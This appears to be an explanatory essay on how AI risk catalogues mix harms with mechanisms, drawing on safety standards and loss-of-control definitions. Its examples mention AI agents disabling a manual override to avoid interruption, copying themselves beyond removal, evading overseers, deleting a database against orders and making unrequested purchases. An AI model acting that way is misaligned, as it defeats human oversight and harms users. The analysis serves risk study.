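# Harms and mechanisms in arguments about AI risk, and what changes when they are separated

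## What is the difference between a harm, a hazard and a mechanism?

AI risk assessment examines how artificial intelligence could do damage, how likely and how bad the damage would be, and what would reduce it. It usually starts with a list, which typically names bioweapons, cyberattacks, misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and loss of control (people no longer able to direct, correct or stop AI systems). The list mixes different kinds of things. A bioweapon is an object, a cyberattack is an act, and misalignment is a property of a system. A misaligned system that nobody has switched on has hurt no one. The list also leaves out whoever or whatever would suffer, such as people killed, an electricity grid ruined or a government brought down. Concern about these outcomes is presumably why people write such lists.

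Part of the confusion comes from the word "risk", which can mean either a harm or its cause. People say that lung cancer is a major risk for smokers, and also that smoking is a major risk to health. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists these as two of five established senses. The others are the probability of the unwanted event, that probability multiplied by the event's severity, and the situation of someone who knows the probabilities when making a decision. The French word *risque* also covers the potential source of harm, according to *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A list of risks can therefore correctly include both "cyberattack" and "mass death". But if someone counts or ranks the entries, a cause and its effect can look like separate dangers, as if a health ministry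 might compare smoking with lung cancer and tackle the larger.

### Two standard vocabularies

Engineers who write safety standards distinguish a harm from a hazard. Their main reference is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which is written for people drafting any kind of standard. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is one that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. If a supermarket floor is wet, the wet patch is the hazard, a slip is the hazardous event and a broken hip is the harm. In this scheme, the probability of the broken hip depends on how many shoppers cross the patch, how often one of them slips, and how likely that person is to catch themselves.

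That definition of harm works for products such as saws and toasters, but it leaves out a rigged election or a state that is no longer accountable to its citizens, and both come up constantly in arguments about AI. For AI, then, harm has to mean damage to anyone or anything that matters, including the loss of political freedom. An asset is whatever people want to protect from harm, such as a person, a substation, a parliament or a freedom. This extends the definition less than it may seem to, because *Setting a Safety Boundary*, a text for safety analysts, already counts information, public image and production output among the "valuable assets", along with people, buildings and the natural environment.

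ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard numbered ISO 31000, starts somewhere else. Risk there is the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A risk source is an element that could give rise to risk, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is an outcome of an event that affects objectives, for better or worse. ISO (2022), in the companion vocabulary ISO 31073, gives the reason for such breadth: organisations increasingly use risk management to pursue opportunities as well as to fend off threats. (A committee draft of a third edition of the standard, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), went to ballot on 7 January 2026.)

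So the two families disagree about whose outcomes count and whether those outcomes have to be bad. If a company's new model sells far better than forecast, that counts as a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51. If a model helps a stranger poison a town's reservoir, the poisoning clearly causes harm under Guide 51. Under ISO 31000, it counts only through its effect on one of the company's objectives, such as obeying the law, keeping its reputation or, if the company has adopted this objective, protecting the public.

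Guide 51 also differs from ISO 31000 in ending the sequence of events at the harm. In ISO 31000, the sequence has no natural end, because an event can itself be a risk source and consequences can cascade. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) took the stages of its review from ISO 31000 but gave priority to Guide 51 for content, arguing that protecting human life is the main objective for the most capable AI systems.

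### From source to harm

Combined, these vocabularies give a chain that runs from a source through a mechanism, a hazard and an event to harm to an asset. The source is whatever starts the chain, such as a person with a grudge or a defect in a program. The mechanism is the causal route from the source towards damage, or one step on that route, and "pathway" means the whole route. The hazard is a state or condition that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances, and the event is what happens when those circumstances occur.

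Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, compresses the last part of the chain into a formula:

hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

In this branch of engineering, a loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system refuse to accept. A cloud of toxic gas over a chemical plant is a hazard. It causes a loss if the wind carries it into a town, but only an incident if the wind blows it out to sea. Leveson rejects the looser definition of a hazard as anything with the potential to do harm (Guide 51 comes close to it), because nearly every state of every system has that potential. Any aircraft in flight can crash, for example, and designers can't remove that potential without grounding it. It is more useful to define the hazard as two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation, because the system should never be in that state. Similarly, a useful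 hazard for AI would be "a model that gives any stranger a recipe for nerve gas", which its developer can set out to prevent, rather than "a model that understands chemistry", which chemists want.

Hazard is the least settled of the three words. In aviation it often means the mountain, whereas for Leveson it means the aircraft flying too near the mountain. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialize in the assurance of critical systems, place all hazards in the environment. Peter Ladkin accepted Leveson's earlier definitions as the best account of what engineers mean, but used a simple example to argue that her definitions of hazard and risk fail. Which definition is right matters little for sorting a list of AI risks, as long as the list separates hazards, such as the mountain, from harms, such as the passengers' deaths.

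Safeguards, which make a harm less likely or less severe, can act on any link. ISO/IEC rank designing the hazard out first, fitting guards second and instructing users last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. How much a safeguard covers also depends on which link it acts on. A filter that stops a model from writing attack code blocks one mechanism, whereas a hospital's diesel generator protects patients whatever cut the power. Adding safeguards helps less than multiplying their failure rates would imply if one cause can defeat several of them. In Hansson's example, three safety valves in one factory hall each fail one time in a thousand, but the chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion because a single fire or botched round of maintenance can disable them all.

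A risk factor makes many pathways to harm more likely without being a link in the chain itself. For example, competition between AI developers can shorten testing, weaken filters and hurry customers into handing over controls they would otherwise have kept.

### One harm with four mechanisms

Suppose several million people lose electricity for ten days in January. The harm is what happens to them: people die from cold, home ventilators stop, insulin spoils, pipes burst, and workers lose wages. AI could cause this in at least four ways. Two involve an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions.

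| Source | Mechanism | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user | The user has a model find flaws in the grid operator's software and write code to exploit them | An outsider can open circuit breakers |
| An operating agent with a wrong picture of the grid | The agent misjudges the load and switches off the wrong lines | The remaining lines carry more than they can bear |
| An agent pursuing its own aim | The agent disables the manual override so that nobody can interrupt it | Engineers cannot take back the switching |
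| A faulty shared software component | One bad update reaches the control rooms and their backups together | Operators can neither see the grid nor steer it |

All four rows can lead to the same event, in which areas disconnect one after another until the whole region loses power, but none leads there automatically. In the third row, it might take a storm that the engineers would have handled manually.

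Government bodies already worry about most of this. Nine agencies from seven countries signed *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for the operators of essential services. CISA and its partners list bypassed safety processes among the dangers, along with process models that drift over time, which is one way an agent could get a wrong picture of the grid. In April 2024, the US Department of Energy (DOE) had divided the risks of AI to energy infrastructure into four categories: AI that fails by accident, attacks on AI systems, the use of AI for hostile ends, and a compromised supply chain for AI software. These categories are all mechanisms, which seems a sensible way to sort the risks, since the assessment already covered only one asset, energy infrastructure.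 However, an agent pursuing its own aim does not clearly fit any of the four. The table above also has no row for an attacker who fools the grid's own AI, so neither list of mechanisms is complete.

A list of mechanisms can hide the total chance of a harm. If, for example, each of the four rows had a 1 per cent chance of blacking out the region in a given year, and the four were independent, the chance of a blackout from at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent, but a register that listed them separately would show only four entries of 1 per cent.

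One mechanism can also lead to several harms. Automated discovery of software flaws, the first step in the first row, could expose hospital records, savings accounts, a city's water treatment or the email of an opposition party, as well as the power grid. It would appear five times in a register sorted by asset, but only once in a register sorted by mechanism, next to the people who know how to deal with it. The ability is not bad in itself, because the grid operator can use the same tool to find the flaw first and fix it.

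### A test for sorting any entry

One question sorts most entries: if this happened and nothing followed from it, would anyone be worse off? If the answer is yes, the entry is a harm. If it is no, the entry belongs earlier in the chain or is a risk factor. Deaths pass at once. A software flaw that a model finds and nobody exploits leaves everyone as they were, and so does a modified virus that stays in its freezer until somebody destroys it. ("Bioweapons", on a list of risks, is generally shorthand for the epidemic, and people dying in an epidemic certainly pass.)

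Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, found that a Microsoft taxonomy classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. By the test above it is not one, because a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until there is a failure it should have stopped. Pownall and Kanayama distinguish by time instead, calling damage that has already occurred a harm and a negative impact still to come a risk. The test above distinguishes kinds of things, regardless of when they occur. Deaths next year would be harms that have not happened yet, and a flaw that went unexploited last year is still a step on a route to harm.

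The question has no clear answer when people disagree about what matters. If a stranger reads someone's medical notes, tells no one and forgets them, some people will say that nothing bad happened and others will say that the reading itself was a harm. People disagree about whether loss of control is itself a harm for a similar reason.

### How the boundary changes the answer

The power failure can be classified differently under the same definitions, because its classification depends on which system is being analysed, and therefore on whose losses count. If the lights went out for ten days and nothing followed, the residents would be no worse off, so for them the failure is an event on the way to harm. But the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis, lists loss of power generation as an example of a loss, alongside loss of life. That makes sense for a utility, whose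 purpose is to supply power. For a hospital, the same outage is a hazard, a state in which patients will die if the generator also fails.

Analysts choose that boundary. Leveson calls the choice arbitrary but important, and advises including the conditions that the designer has some control over. The designers of a chemical plant cannot control the wind or stop people from building houses nearby, so it makes sense for them to define the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals. If the analysis also includes the local government, houses too close to the plant become something to prevent. Leveson's plainest example is an automatic door. Considered alone, its hazard is closing on someone. In a burning building, failing to open is also a hazard, and on a train, so is opening between stations.

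Bloomfield and Rushby name narrow system boundaries as a cause of failure in complex systems. This matters for AI because it is tempting to draw the boundary around the model alone. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never certifies software separately. They want the boundary to include the delivery of AI services too, down to the distribution of updates, and cite the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, when a faulty update to a security product disabled computers around the world. That crash fits the fourth row of the table, though it didn't involve AI. A wider boundary is hard to draw in practice because customers adapt models and build them into other products. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list the resulting dependencies, which leaves blind spots where one company's system meets another's.

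The boundary also determines whether a risk falls under safety or security. In the classical senses that Bloomfield and Rushby use, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. (People who work on AI tend to use "safety" for a much wider range of harms.) If a malicious user causes a blackout by using a model to attack the power grid, the developer has a safety problem, because its system is the model and the model is damaging the world outside. The same blackout is a security problem for the grid operator, whose system is the grid. If the user had to break through the model's filters first, the developer also has a security problem.

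### Frontier safety frameworks and model cards

AI developers publish two kinds of document in which these distinctions matter. Model cards and system cards accompany the release of a particular model and describe its uses, limits, test results and risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers have adopted them unevenly, and most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems.

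A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Most such frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require the developer to act when a model reaches them. In US aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues report that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits apply at or near the end of the chain of events, where people die. A capability threshold applies much nearer the start. It specifies what a model can do, but not who would use the ability, against what, or how many people it would hurt.

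## Do the main catalogues of AI risk mix harms with mechanisms?

A catalogue can be clear whether it lists only harms or only causes, just as a hospital could sort its casualties by injury or by what injured them.

Some catalogues of AI risk list only harms and others list only mechanisms, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes one of each. Shelby and colleagues (2023) used five categories of harm, including unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some people and damage to social systems. Yampolskiy (2016) classified risks only by cause, according to whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release.

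The best-known catalogues are harder to judge. The only way to find out whether they mix harms with mechanisms is to ask, for each entry, whether anyone would be worse off if it happened and led to nothing else.

### Four catalogues under the test

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 DeepMind paper by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, sorts 21 risks into six areas. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks has four categories: malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Both are now mostly of historical interest, though later catalogues still build on the first. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses eight risks.

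The largest catalogue is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, sorted into seven domains. The domains divide into 24 subdomains, and the paper's preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), defines each one.

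| Catalogue | Category | Harms | Earlier in the chain, or risk factors | Both, or disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All four | – | Malicious use; AI races; organizational risks; rogue AIs | – |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance by social group | – | – |
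| | Information hazards | – | Leaking or inferring sensitive information | Leaking private information; inferring private information |
| | Misinformation harms | Material harm from misinformation, as in medicine or law | False or misleading information; nudging users towards unethical or illegal acts | – |
| | Malicious uses | Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Cheaper disinformation; help with fraud; help with malicious code | – |
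| | Human-computer interaction harms | Harmful stereotypes | Human-like systems that invite overreliance; openings to exploit users' trust | – |
| | Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental harm; inequality and worse jobs; undermined creative economies | – | Unequal access to benefits |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | – | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation |
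| | Malfunctions | – | Reliability challenges | Loss of control |
| | Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy | – | – |
| Slattery and colleagues | Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | – | – |
| | Privacy and security | – | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Compromise of privacy |
| | Misinformation | – | False or misleading information | Pollution of the information ecosystem |
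| | Malicious actors and misuse | – | – | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and manipulation |
| | Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Overreliance and unsafe use | – |
| | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm | Competitive dynamics; governance failure | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |
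| | AI system safety, failures and limitations | – | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks | AI welfare and rights |

Several of these placements are arguable. Unequal access could be a harm or a cause, because people who can't afford the hardware to run a model lose nothing they had before but fall behind those who can. A scam includes a loss to the victim only if it succeeds. The MIT entry covers both successful and failed scams, while Weidinger and colleagues wrote about *facilitating* fraud, which happens before anyone is defrauded. AI welfare belongs among the harms only if AI systems have any welfare to lose. Even if a few entries moved, every mixed list would still contain both harms and causes. Weidinger and colleagues have ten harms, eight causes and three entries that could be either. The MIT subdomains include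 seven harms, ten causes and seven that could be either.

### Lists of causes

Hendrycks and colleagues called their four categories proximate causes. Malicious use is an intentional cause, a race is an environmental one, organizational failure is an accidental one, and a rogue AI is an internal one. The catastrophes, such as a deadly engineered pathogen or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, are outcomes in their scenarios.

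"Proximate" doesn't describe a race well, because a race is usually several steps away from anyone's death. In one of the paper's examples, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and a malicious person obtains it. That single catastrophe involves three of the four categories. The race is a risk factor, while the leak and the malicious use are later steps that lead to the catastrophe. Adding up the four categories would therefore count some catastrophes more than once because the causes overlap, but none of the categories is itself a harm.

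Bengio and colleagues also group risks by how harm comes about. Their headings are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that result from widespread use of AI across society). They describe the scheme as a way to analyse "different mechanisms of harm", and warn that the three categories overlap and leave things out. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm, which could come about in any of the three ways.

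The eight sections under those headings are less uniform. A cyberattack is a cause, whereas lost wages and lost autonomy are harms. Manipulation is both a harm and a cause. Bengio and colleagues report that many ethicists regard it as harmful in itself, because a manipulated person is not in control of their own behaviour. Fraudsters also use it to get people to transfer money, and in some scenarios an AI system uses it to evade the people overseeing it.

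Identifying what makes AI-generated content harmful also helps in choosing a safeguard. If a criminal clones a relative's voice to ask for money, the harm depends on deception, so a tool that exposes the clone prevents it. Sexual images of children do harm even when everyone knows that a machine made them, so labelling them as AI-generated gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues make this point themselves, in a section whose title, "AI-generated content and criminal activity", covers both cases.

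### Lists that record both

Weidinger and colleagues took a better approach in 2021 by listing the mechanism and the types of harm separately for each risk area. For information hazards, the mechanism is that a model outputs private or safety-critical information that was in its training data or that it can infer from that data. The harms are privacy violations and safety risks.

Weidinger and colleagues wanted to identify the mechanism because the origin of a harm may suggest a remedy. If a model leaks private data because the data was in its training set, a developer can remove the data before training. They add that the origin is an imperfect guide, since other measures also work, such as restricting who can use the model or training it with differential privacy. This technique limits how much a model can reveal about any one person.

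The paper separates harms from mechanisms inconsistently. Its six areas are not parallel, since "Malicious Uses" names a mechanism and "Misinformation Harms" names a harm. It lists the production of malicious code among the harms of malicious use, although the code harms nobody until someone runs it. For the area that covers automation and the environment, the stated mechanism is that applications built on language models benefit some groups more than others. This nearly restates the inequality it is supposed to explain, and it doesn't explain the environmental damage, which comes largely from the energy that models consume.

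*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) partly separates harms from mechanisms. It renames the last area "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms", which removes automation, a cause, from the area's name. It also discusses the causal mechanism separately for each risk already observed in language models, but gives only a coarser outline of anticipated risks.

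Harms and mechanisms are easier to separate in records of real incidents, because someone has already been affected. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) defines harm as an outcome that negatively affects people and their interests, and risk as the magnitude and likelihood of harm. The paper takes its harm categories partly from Weidinger and colleagues, counts how often each occurs in reported incidents, and maps the harms to the people affected and to the underlying problem. It can therefore record the harm, victim and cause of a single incident separately, without having to choose one of them as the incident's category.

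### Are MIT's seven domains all of one kind?

Slattery and colleagues ran into this difficulty while combining other people's lists. Some sources classified the causes of risks in general terms, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others listed narrower hazards or harms, such as "Noisy Training Data". The researchers could not fit both kinds into one scheme, so they built two separate ones.

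Their causal taxonomy codes each risk by entity (human or AI), intent and timing, the same three questions Yampolskiy used. The 2025 version of the database held 1,612 risks, of which the sources attributed 41 per cent to AI and 39 per cent to humans. Intentional risks made up 34 per cent and unintentional risks 35 per cent, and 62 per cent of risks arose after deployment. Under each heading, some risks fitted neither answer or were unclear, including 31 per cent for intent.

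The repository's domain taxonomy sorts the same risks into the seven domains. A user can combine the two taxonomies, for example to separate deliberate from unintended cases within the discrimination domain. This arrangement is sensible, and it reflects the difference between causes and outcomes.

Only some of the taxonomy's domains classify risks by their effects, although Slattery and colleagues describe the whole domain taxonomy that way in the 2026 version. Discrimination and toxicity are effects, but "Malicious actors and misuse" is defined by who causes the harm and why, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" is almost entirely about properties of systems. A model can be hard to interpret without having affected anyone. The preprint's description, "hazards or harms", was more accurate.

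The subdomains also mix harms with mechanisms. The domain "Socioeconomic and environmental harms" includes competition between developers and the failure of regulators to keep up, which are risk factors. One subdomain, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", covers nearly the whole chain from mechanism to harm. Another, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers abilities that could lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent might reasonably go into either subdomain.

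Some of this is inherited. Slattery and colleagues built their taxonomies by taking the best-fitting existing scheme and revising it until it could hold every risk, and six of their seven domains closely match the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues. But they did not keep the two lines that stated each area's mechanism and its harms. The causal taxonomy only partly replaces those lines. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes it as classifying how, when and why risks occur, but it codes only entity, intent and timing, which leaves out most of the "how". Using a model to write malware and using one to imitate a bank manager's voice are both coded as human, intentional and post-deployment.

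Slattery and colleagues deliberately coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation, so if the sources mix causes and harms, the index will too. The fourth version of the index added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Mixed domains are not a problem for someone who wants to know what has been published about, say, overreliance on chatbots.

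### The charge of conflation

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) says that most taxonomies mix risks (meaning abstract harms), the mechanisms by which those risks surface, and causes or interventions. Its example is a catalogue that lists "dataset bias", a mechanism, beside "discriminatory outcomes", a harm, and "lack of team diversity", a root cause.

They work for Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, and the complaint comes from that work. An auditor has to decide what to measure, where to look for it and what to recommend. For example, an auditor would measure discriminatory outcomes and might recommend changing the make-up of the development team, but a flat list doesn't separate things to measure from things to change.

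Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the leaking of personal information as their worked example. One mechanism is disclosure, in which a model reveals data that somebody entered into its current context. Another is memorization, in which it repeats personal data from its training. They applied their grading to published test results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model disclosed email addresses in 0 per cent of trials when the prompt contained no example of a model doing so, in 51 per cent after one example and in 84 per cent after three. If they had listed only "privacy", or averaged the three figures, they would have hidden how sharply disclosure rose when the prompt included examples.

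They also grade the two mechanisms on different scales. Disclosure gets the worst severity score from a rate of 60 per cent, memorization already from 30 per cent, because someone whose data was in the training set has no idea that the model holds it. So the mechanism affects how bad they judge the harm to be, and separating the two doesn't make them independent. (The separation also leaves a visible empty slot wherever they have named a mechanism but not yet designed a test for it.)

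The charge is plausible, and the table above supports it for three of the four catalogues, all except that of Hendrycks and colleagues. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues offer no count to support "most", and they don't say which catalogue their example comes from. They also use their own terms inconsistently. They call dataset bias a mechanism immediately after giving unrepresentative training data as an example of a cause. The mechanisms they list under unfair outcomes for protected groups include worse service for some groups and unequal access to jobs and credit. Those are kinds of unfair outcome, and the people affected are already worse off.

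Their ten top-level categories also fail the test. Environmental impact is a harm, reliability is a property of a system, agentic AI is a type of system, and a lack of organisational readiness is a risk factor. The separation they advertise appears inside each entry, which is probably where an auditor needs it most.

Pownall and Kanayama had made a similar complaint a year earlier on behalf of AIAAIC, a group that records incidents involving AI. Besides the Microsoft taxonomy, they criticised a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell for listing security breaches as a type of harm alongside lost money and damaged reputations. The test supports this criticism, since a breach that nobody exploits does its victim little harm beyond the cost of repair. They also objected that a Google DeepMind paper on language models used "risk" and "harm" interchangeably, and that the first *International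 AI Safety Report* cited AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

Pownall and Kanayama worried more that companies talk about risks to avoid talking about damage already done. That could happen even with a perfectly sorted catalogue, since a company could list only future harms and still say nothing about its present customers. Pownall and Kanayama also warned of misguided legislation, but they didn't point to a law that went wrong because its drafters confused the words.

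### Misuse, accident and structure

People who are content with a list of causes still disagree about which causes belong on it. The traditional division is between misuse, in which somebody wants the bad outcome, and accident, in which nobody does. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued for adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation people act in. For example, AI might make it harder to tell an attacker from a defender, or make a competition look winner-take-all. Such changes could make a war more likely even if every system worked as intended and nobody set out to start one.

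In the post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues against dividing existential risk ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) from AI into accident and misuse. Krueger believes that most of this risk is structural, like climate change. Krueger objects that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, and that calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world and most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

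Many of the replies were about the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounded more forgiving to Shah, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but feared that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. The critics have the better case about the word itself, since aviation investigators and Leveson both use "accident" without excusing anybody.

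Steven Byrnes defended the distinction that the words express. Newcomers who hear that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might kill everyone tend to assume that someone would order it to, and Byrnes wanted a way to say that the people who switched it on might not have wanted that. Rob Bensinger thought the distinction was natural because developers either intended the bad result or didn't. In Bensinger's view, someone who tries to become dictator but can't control the AI belongs with the accidents, because what that person wanted makes no difference to what happens.

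Byrnes nevertheless came to agree that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for AGI. Suppose two countries each tell their AI to win a war, and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems did what their designers asked, so this is not an accident in Byrnes's sense, and neither government need have misused its AI. This case is a stronger objection to the dichotomy than any argument about blame, because it fits neither category. A commenter called zeshen still saw some use in the categories, because they point to different remedies. With guns, safety protocols help to prevent accidental shootings, laws help to prevent school massacres, and better international relations help to prevent wars. Krueger replied that AI is not much like guns.

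The category of misalignment causes similar trouble. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace 2020, AI Impacts) gives the usual definitions, which depend on who wanted the bad outcome: the people involved (misuse), the AI but not its creators (misalignment), or nobody in power (accident). Grace found these definitions less helpful once she had a specific scenario in mind. In her example, Bob gets a great business, AI systems with their own values control the future, and everyone else loses. This outcome requires both Bob's indifference to other people and the AI's misalignment, so there is no good answer to the question of which is responsible.

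In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems act as agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to act on its own, and what follows will look much the same as if it had acted unprompted. Many of the technical defences are also similar. A company needs much of the same equipment to monitor its users for misuse as to monitor its models, and detecting a model that is waiting for a chance to misbehave resembles detecting one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted.

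Ngo also argued that the size of the actor can matter more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. Publishing powerful models looks dangerous if the main worry about bioweapons is terrorists, but it might help everyone else defend themselves if the worry is governments, which will have such models anyway. Ngo's replacement category is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, whoever leads it.

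Ngo objects that misuse and misalignment differ only at the start of the causal chain, while many safeguards act on later links. That seems right for monitoring. But the new category excludes failures in which no person or AI is seeking power, such as the blackout caused by an agent that misjudges the load on the grid. The source also still matters for some safeguards, since checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist but won't correct a model's aims.

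Krueger, Grace and Ngo all think that the lines between causes are in the wrong place. None of them objects to listing causes alongside harms. If everyone adopted "structural risk" and "misaligned coalition", readers of the resulting list would still not learn who gets hurt. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have the opposite complaint, which better causal categories would not resolve.

### Which catalogues are confused?

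Hendrycks and colleagues don't confuse harms with mechanisms, and neither does Yampolskiy. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they sort risks by cause, and the open question about their list is whether races and rogue AIs are the right causes to name. Bengio and colleagues do mix harms and mechanisms in their eight sections, but this causes readers little trouble because the headings are consistent and nobody adds the sections up. Weidinger and colleagues mix them more thoroughly, but supply most of what a reader needs to separate them.

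The MIT domains are the clearest case of confusion, because Slattery and colleagues call them effects and publish the share of risks in each. In the 2025 version, system safety, failures and limitations had 26 per cent of the entries, and discrimination and toxicity had 15 per cent. But the same case can fall under both domains. If a hiring tool rejects qualified disabled applicants because its training data included too few people like them, the tool's lack of robustness belongs to the larger domain and the rejected applicants to the smaller one. A policymaker might miss this overlap, conclude that experts have identified more ways for systems to fail than for people to suffer discrimination, and set priorities accordingly. When we add up the published percentages by subdomain, about 45 per cent of the entries fall under causes or risk factors and about 27 per cent under harms, with most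 of the rest under labels that cover both. These figures describe how people write about AI risk. Comparing the dangers themselves would require going back through the entries and recording who would be worse off in each.

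## Is loss of control a harm or a way that harm comes about?

Loss of control is hard to classify as either a harm or a way that harm comes about, because the term is usually applied to both. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto thousands of servers where nobody can remove it, and then does nothing. Only the servers' owners are worse off, so for everyone else the escape is at most a step towards harm. Now suppose that AI systems run a country's economy, courts and government, and that its citizens can never again change how any of it works. Many people would call that a harm even if the systems ran the country well.

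Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, trace the difficulty to the word "control". Most writers use it to mean the ability to constrain what an AI does, but people ultimately want control of the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Writers often imply that losing the first kind of control leads to losing the second, and Chin and colleagues complain that it isn't always clear how. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control in this sense through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it.

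Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, similarly distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over their decisions. They compare this to the Soviet Union, where citizens ceded control to the party and the party's leaders ended up maintaining a system that nobody fully controlled.

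### What the definitions require

Two definitions of loss of control are more authoritative than the rest because many experts and institutions worked on them. One is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, and the other is in the first *International AI Safety Report*. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *The Loss of Control Playbook* for the research organisation Apollo Research and found that they differ on what counts as loss of control.

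The Code defines loss of control as covering risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss doesn't have to last. The first *International AI Safety Report* counts only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues wondered whether this included cases in which people could regain control, but only with great difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes such cases, since it requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

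The definitions classify some past incidents differently. In one of Stix and colleagues' examples, a coding agent deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both cases fit the Code's definition if we read it literally, because neither user could reliably direct the system, but they don't fit the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control at once.

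Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such small cases, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. A minimum severity therefore applies, but it comes from elsewhere in the Code. Loss of control is also one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

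Neither definition includes harm. The Code refers to risks *from* losing the ability to direct a model, which makes the loss a source of risk. Other definitions do include harm. The research organisation RAND, for example, requires a failure of oversight "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". By contrast, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

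| Definition | Must control be hard to regain? | Minimum severity | Is harm part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Yes, with no clear path back | None | No |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Yes, extremely costly or impossible | None, apart from the cost of regaining control | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | No | Significant impact on the EU market, from the Code's general test | No |
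| RAND, 2025 | No | Consequences that could be catastrophic | Yes |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence*, 2026 | No | None | No |

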